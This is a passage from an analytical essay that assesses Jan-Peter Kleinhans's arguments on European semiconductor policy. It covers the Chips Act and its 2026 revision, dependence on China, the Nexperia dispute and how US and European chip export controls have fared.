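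Hess and Kleinhans preferred long-term mapping of the value chain, meant to support decisions such as which foreign takeovers to block rather than to predict next month's supply. SNV did some of this work itself. In 2021 it compared countries' chip research by counting contributions to three leading conferences over 25 years, and also looked at which countries worked together. Kleinhans, Hess and Hemmen updated the study in 2023. Conference papers are a reasonable measure of research, but they don't show whether a country can turn research into products that sell. The 2023 study of start-up funding partly fills that gap.

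### How the two positions have fared

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2025 that Europe is very unlikely to reach its 20% goal, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030. Four years earlier, Kleinhans already thought the goal was doomed because Europe had no meaningful market for the most advanced chips, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Europe should invest in chip design, not a mega-fab* (2021).

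The Commission explains the shortfall differently. Its official Pierre Chastanet told Science|Business that other countries had greatly increased their investment, and that Europe had kept its share while the world market doubled. Both explanations may be right. Keeping a steady share of a market that doubled is an achievement, though it is hard to say how much of it the Act caused. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a notice from a European electronics-research association, credits the Act with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment, though some of that might have happened without it.

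Intel's planned fabs in Magdeburg were the closest Europe came to the kind of project Kleinhans opposed. Intel intended to spend €30 billion there, with a large German subsidy, but cancelled the project in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that the company had invested too much, too soon, without adequate demand. This supports Kleinhans's claim that subsidies can't replace customers. It is weaker evidence about Europe in particular, because Intel was in financial trouble and also cutting back elsewhere.

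The TSMC-led fab in Dresden is a more mixed case. In 2021 Kleinhans wrongly thought a new TSMC fab in the EU was less likely than Intel opening its Irish fabs to outside customers. But the Dresden fab fits his advice well, because it is to make 12 to 28 nanometre chips, mainly for cars and industry, and TSMC's partners Bosch, Infineon and NXP need such chips. The fab also supports the Commission's view that subsidies can bring an Asian manufacturer to Europe when there is local demand.

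The growth of AI has made it riskier to rely on Europe's existing strengths. AI-related chips may make up over 70% of the market by 2030, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Europe's chipmakers are strongest in chips for cars and industry. ASML is better placed because the fabs that make advanced AI chips need its machines. Kleinhans's call for investment in processor design looks more important now, although acting on it is as difficult as it was in 2021.

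On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new version of the Chips Act, based on a diagnosis close to Kleinhans's. According to the same parliamentary briefing, the proposal is meant to correct a law that focused too much on very large factories and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment also names weak demand for advanced chips made in the EU as a cause of Europe's dependence. Industry has made similar arguments. In Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026), the trade association Technology Industries of Finland welcomed the framework but said its success would depend on where the money goes and who decides.

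The Commission has not accepted his criticism of the emergency powers. According to the legislation tracker BILL (2026), the proposal keeps priority orders and common purchasing for crises and adds measures to encourage demand, such as guidance on public procurement. The impact assessment also treats the authorities' lack of supply-chain information as a problem to solve, whereas Kleinhans wanted companies to do the detailed monitoring. He predicted in 2024 that a revised Act would probably change things on paper but not in practice. Parliament is still considering the proposal, so it is too early to test that prediction.

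## Managing dependence on China instead of cutting it off

Kleinhans expected Europe and the United States to keep depending on Chinese companies for some chips, and China to keep depending on Western technology. He wanted governments to manage this mutual dependence rather than try to end it. He argued this most fully in his June 2022 testimony to the US commission, which had asked him what "resilience" should mean for the chip supply.

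### Resilience and its three goals

Kleinhans proposed defining resilience as the ability to "withstand and cope with challenges that arise from interdependencies with China's semiconductor ecosystem". By this definition, a country can buy Chinese chips and still be resilient if it can cope when something goes wrong. He rejected complete separation partly because Chinese companies dominate rare earth metals, circuit boards and the final assembly of electronics. Moving chip factories elsewhere would therefore leave much of the dependence in place.

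He wanted policymakers to say which of three goals a measure serves. National security means the armed forces can get the chips they need and adversaries can't get technology with military uses. Global supply chain resilience means the industry as a whole recovers quickly from shocks such as natural disasters. Technological competitiveness means a country's companies keep developing better products. He had worked out these categories with John Lee in *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context* (Lee and Kleinhans, 2021), which rates eight production steps on nine criteria, such as the risk of espionage and the difficulty of entering the market.

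His first example was back-end manufacturing. It is easier to tamper with a chip during testing and packaging than in a front-end fab, for instance by adding a "kill switch". Moving back-end work from China to allied countries would therefore help national security. It could also help competitiveness, because new packaging methods increasingly determine how well a chip performs. But Kleinhans expected little benefit for global resilience, since back-end plants are less concentrated than the most advanced fabs.

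His second example was a reserve of the gases that fabs use. Neon and xenon came mainly from Ukraine and Russia, and helium mainly from Russia and Qatar. A reserve would improve resilience by keeping fabs running if deliveries stopped. Kleinhans thought it would do nothing for competitiveness, or for national security, since nobody can sabotage a chip through the gases used to make it.

That last judgment is too narrow by his own definition, which includes the armed forces' access to chips. A neon shortage could stop production of military chips as well as civilian ones. But the exercise is still useful. If the aim is to prevent sabotage, for example, a government should spend money on trusted packaging plants rather than a gas reserve.

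### How far the West depends on China

Between early 2017 and early 2022, suppliers shipped $94 billion of chipmaking equipment to China, more than to any other country and 2.6 times as much as to the United States. Some of it went to foreign-owned fabs. Export restrictions already kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so the equipment was for processes above 10 nanometres. China had the world's largest capacity at 180 nanometres and above, and the second largest, after Taiwan, between 40 and 180. Cars and industrial machines use many chips from these older processes, and Kleinhans thought other countries would increasingly buy these chips from China.

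The equipment figures are good evidence that Chinese capacity would grow, but they don't show who would buy the chips. A Chinese fab that supplies Chinese carmakers doesn't make Europe dependent on China.

Kleinhans also told the commission that China and Taiwan together had about 60% of the world's back-end capacity. Lee and Kleinhans put China's own share of the back-end sector at 20% in 2019, up from 5% in 2012. Because the 60% figure includes Taiwan, it is a better measure of what a war over Taiwan would disrupt than of Beijing's power.

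In *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe* (2021), Kleinhans and Lee urged the EU to invest in back-end manufacturing, which they thought policymakers were neglecting. They also warned that Europe would come to depend on chips designed in China, where internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were funding their own design teams.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It produces most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its products in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared that Europe would lose technology and production. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America.

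China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the European company and its Chinese subsidiary remained in conflict, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

The dispute supports Kleinhans's advice to build back-end plants outside China, mainly because it showed the damage an export ban can do. The reason he gave the commission was the risk of tampering. The dispute also counts against his view that moving this work would do little for resilience. Many countries have packaging plants, but a carmaker can't quickly replace a part whose manufacturer packages most of its output in one country. Lee and Kleinhans came closer to describing this problem in 2021, when they warned that the concentration of packaging in Asia exposed front-end manufacturers to interruptions.

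### Minimal viable cooperation

Kleinhans asked the commission whether it would prefer a Chinese chip industry that was mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or one that competed successfully in some markets but still relied heavily on Western technology. He expected Chinese companies to grow stronger whatever the United States did.

He leaned towards the second outcome because a government can only threaten to withhold technology that China still needs. He called his policy "minimal viable cooperation", meaning that Western countries should do enough business with China's chip industry to retain this leverage. They would also have to stay ahead technologically by investing in their existing strengths, such as American chip design.

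He didn't say how much business would be enough, so the idea would be little help to an official deciding whether to license the sale of a particular machine. Kleinhans went further in a chapter with the China researcher Tim Rühlig for *Reverse Dependency* (Rühlig, 2024), a study of 12 technologies in which China might need Europe. They wrote that a European strength gives little leverage if China can replace the product, buy it from another country or manage with an older version. They also asked what Europe wanted to achieve, with possible goals ranging from keeping military technology out of China to freezing China's technological development more broadly. They called the latter "curtailment" and thought it feasible only in lithography.

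Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an obvious objection, because Russia attacked despite its trade with Europe. Kleinhans and Rühlig acknowledged this, and even cited research finding that cutting economic ties would have cost Russia more before the war than it would cost China now. But they argued that the Chinese Communist Party needs economic growth to stay legitimate, so high costs still have "a fair chance" of influencing it. Their argument is a weak reason to expect trade to prevent a war over Taiwan, but it is more plausible for smaller disputes, in which Beijing has less to gain.

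### Three costs of broad export controls

Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Kleinhans supported such controls for technology with a clear military use, but he told the commission that broad controls have three drawbacks.

The first is lost research money. Equipment makers spent 10–15% of their revenue on research and development, and China accounted for more than 30% of their sales. If a company with $10 billion in revenue lost $3 billion in Chinese sales and kept spending the same share on research, its research budget would fall by $300–450 million.

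Chinese customers may also drop American suppliers whose products are still legal, because they fear that the next rule will cover those products. Suppliers from other countries can react in the same way. In an essay for *The Post-October 7 World* (Allen, 2023), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, Julian Ringhof and Kleinhans gave the example of the German chemicals company Merck, which was trying to limit its imports of raw materials into China, especially from the United States. They described this as potentially a reaction to US controls. A report carried by the Republic of Agora (2024) describes similar efforts by Chinese chip companies to "design out" American technology.

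The third drawback is that controls encourage China to develop its own replacements. Kazuto Suzuki describes a precedent in Allen's collection. In 2019, Japan made it harder to export hydrogen fluoride and other materials to South Korea, which responded by increasing its own production. But South Korea already had one of the world's strongest chip industries, and a purified chemical is easier to replace than an advanced lithography machine.

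US restrictions on Huawei had mixed results. In 2020 the United States stopped foundries such as TSMC from making chips Huawei had designed. Huawei, then the leading smartphone maker, almost disappeared from that market. Kleinhans and Lee called chip controls the most effective weapon against the global expansion of Huawei and similar companies in their September 2021 article *Mapping China's place in the global semiconductor industry*.

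Three months later, though, Kleinhans and Lee saw no harm to Chinese chip design as a whole. They thought the restrictions might even have helped it by spreading engineers and money from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, to other firms. Huawei has since helped build a Chinese supply chain, often under other companies' names, according to a brief from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC).

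### The controls of 7 October 2022

Four months after Kleinhans testified, the United States adopted much broader controls. It restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there. Many of the new rules applied to the whole country, while earlier ones had mostly depended on who was buying a product and why.

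Gregory Allen of CSIS, who introduced the collection, said the controls targeted China's development of military AI. The most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies and their allies controlled both the chips and the machines that make them. The controls were therefore meant to stop China from buying the chips and from producing its own.

Defenders of the rules want them to cover civilian buyers too because China has a policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. Kleinhans's own work supports this argument. He and Lee had reported that Alibaba and Baidu worked with state-owned groups on data analysis and cloud computing for military purposes, and that China's military used domestic chip designs in supercomputers that simulate missile flights.

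Defenders can also answer his warning about substitution by pointing out that China had been trying to replace foreign chip equipment since the mid-2000s, long before these controls, and would have continued without them. Kleinhans and Lee had a good reply in Rühlig's study. Chinese fabs had preferred foreign machines because they worked better, which left Chinese toolmakers with few chances to learn from real production. This began to change significantly only around 2020. Controls made foreign supply unreliable, which gave Chinese toolmakers the customers that years of government programmes had failed to provide.

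Supporters of the controls saw a risk in acting alone. Allen warned that the policy would probably backfire if companies from other countries took over the lost American sales. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, the trade lawyer Clete Willems told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rules would help their business in China. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023. Lee and Kleinhans had predicted in 2021 that Washington would seek such deals outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for coordinating export controls.

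Kleinhans has said little about AI chips, and most of it concerns who makes them. He told the commission that Nvidia had over 80% of the market for AI chips in data centres in 2020, and he and Lee named Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu among the Chinese companies designing their own. In 2024 he and Rühlig called the US controls an example of curtailment that cut China off from developing advanced generative AI. This overstated the controls' effect, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have continued to release strong models.

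### Have the controls slowed China?

Kleinhans and defenders of the controls disagree mainly about whether the controls slow China more than they speed up its efforts to replace foreign technology. So far, the answer differs by product.

The controls have caused shortages of AI chips in China. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. Kessler had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but Chinese technology companies have also complained of struggling to get chips, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. At the hearing it covers, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the controls had "bought us some time" while China raced to build a complete chip industry. In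 December 2025, Allen still defended blocking AI chip exports in *Written Testimony* (Allen, 2025) to a Senate committee.

Chinese toolmakers, by contrast, have grown quickly. The combined revenue of the five largest rose from 5.8 billion yuan in 2018 to 24.5 billion in 2022, while the world market grew by 67%. Most of this growth came before October 2022, and state funding contributed to it, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the controls. Beijing has since pushed harder for domestic equipment, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that it was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Charles Wessner of CSIS told a House committee in April 2026 that research he had co-written found that allied export controls had strengthened this push.

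Lithography has been much harder to replace. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The loss of research money that Kleinhans feared has not been visible at ASML, whose sales rose from €21.2 billion in 2022 to €32.7 billion in 2025. This doesn't refute his reasoning, because demand for AI chips helped make up for the restrictions, but they did less financial damage than he expected.

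Relaxing the controls may not restore the dependence he wanted to preserve. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip that the US government had just allowed back on sale. In January 2026 the United States made it possible to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but by then the Chinese government was already treating reliance on Nvidia as a risk.

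The controls have therefore delayed China's progress in advanced AI chips, but they have probably also sped up its replacement of foreign equipment that is easier to copy. This favours defenders of the controls if the next few years of AI development matter most for security. Kleinhans has the better case if the West needs leverage that lasts for decades. His warning is strongest for older equipment, where controls have the least military benefit.

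### German, Dutch and EU controls

The October 2022 controls caused little debate in Germany. Ringhof and Kleinhans found that German companies did not make the restricted AI chips, and that the rules did not cover chemicals, wafers or most German equipment. Infineon, Germany's largest chipmaker, did not discuss the controls on its investor call that November.

German officials told Ringhof and Kleinhans that since 2018 they had become stricter about exports to China of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their aim was to avoid contributing directly to China's military or to repression, not to slow China's technological development in general. Germany preferred controls agreed by many countries. It thought most unilateral measures broke trade law and failed in the long run, and worried that developing countries would see such measures as an attempt to hold them back.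 Ringhof and Kleinhans nevertheless expected German policy to become more restrictive and more closely coordinated within Europe.

*Chip Diplomacy* (Hess and Kleinhans, 2023), published a month later, drew on more than 150 government documents. One of the main American aims was to move parts of the supply chain away from China, while the European Commission concentrated on research, preparing for crises and openness about subsidies. South Korea's partnership with the United States, for example, includes a working group on export controls, while its partnership with the EU includes only a promise to "exchange views" on them. Hess and Kleinhans pointed out that public documents leave out confidential talks, so they may understate how much Europe was doing on export controls. Even so, the contrast helps explain why Kleinhans's advice to coordinate with allies is hard to follow.

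Europe has since moved in the direction he and Ringhof expected. The Netherlands has required export licences for some of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines since September 2023. It extended the rule to more models a year later and to certain measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Germany introduced national export controls on some chip and quantum technology in July 2024.

Since 15 November 2025 the EU's common list has also covered advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block its decisions, so the Commission added items that the Arrangement had not formally adopted. But national governments still decide on individual licences, so the United States and China can continue to pressure the Netherlands directly.
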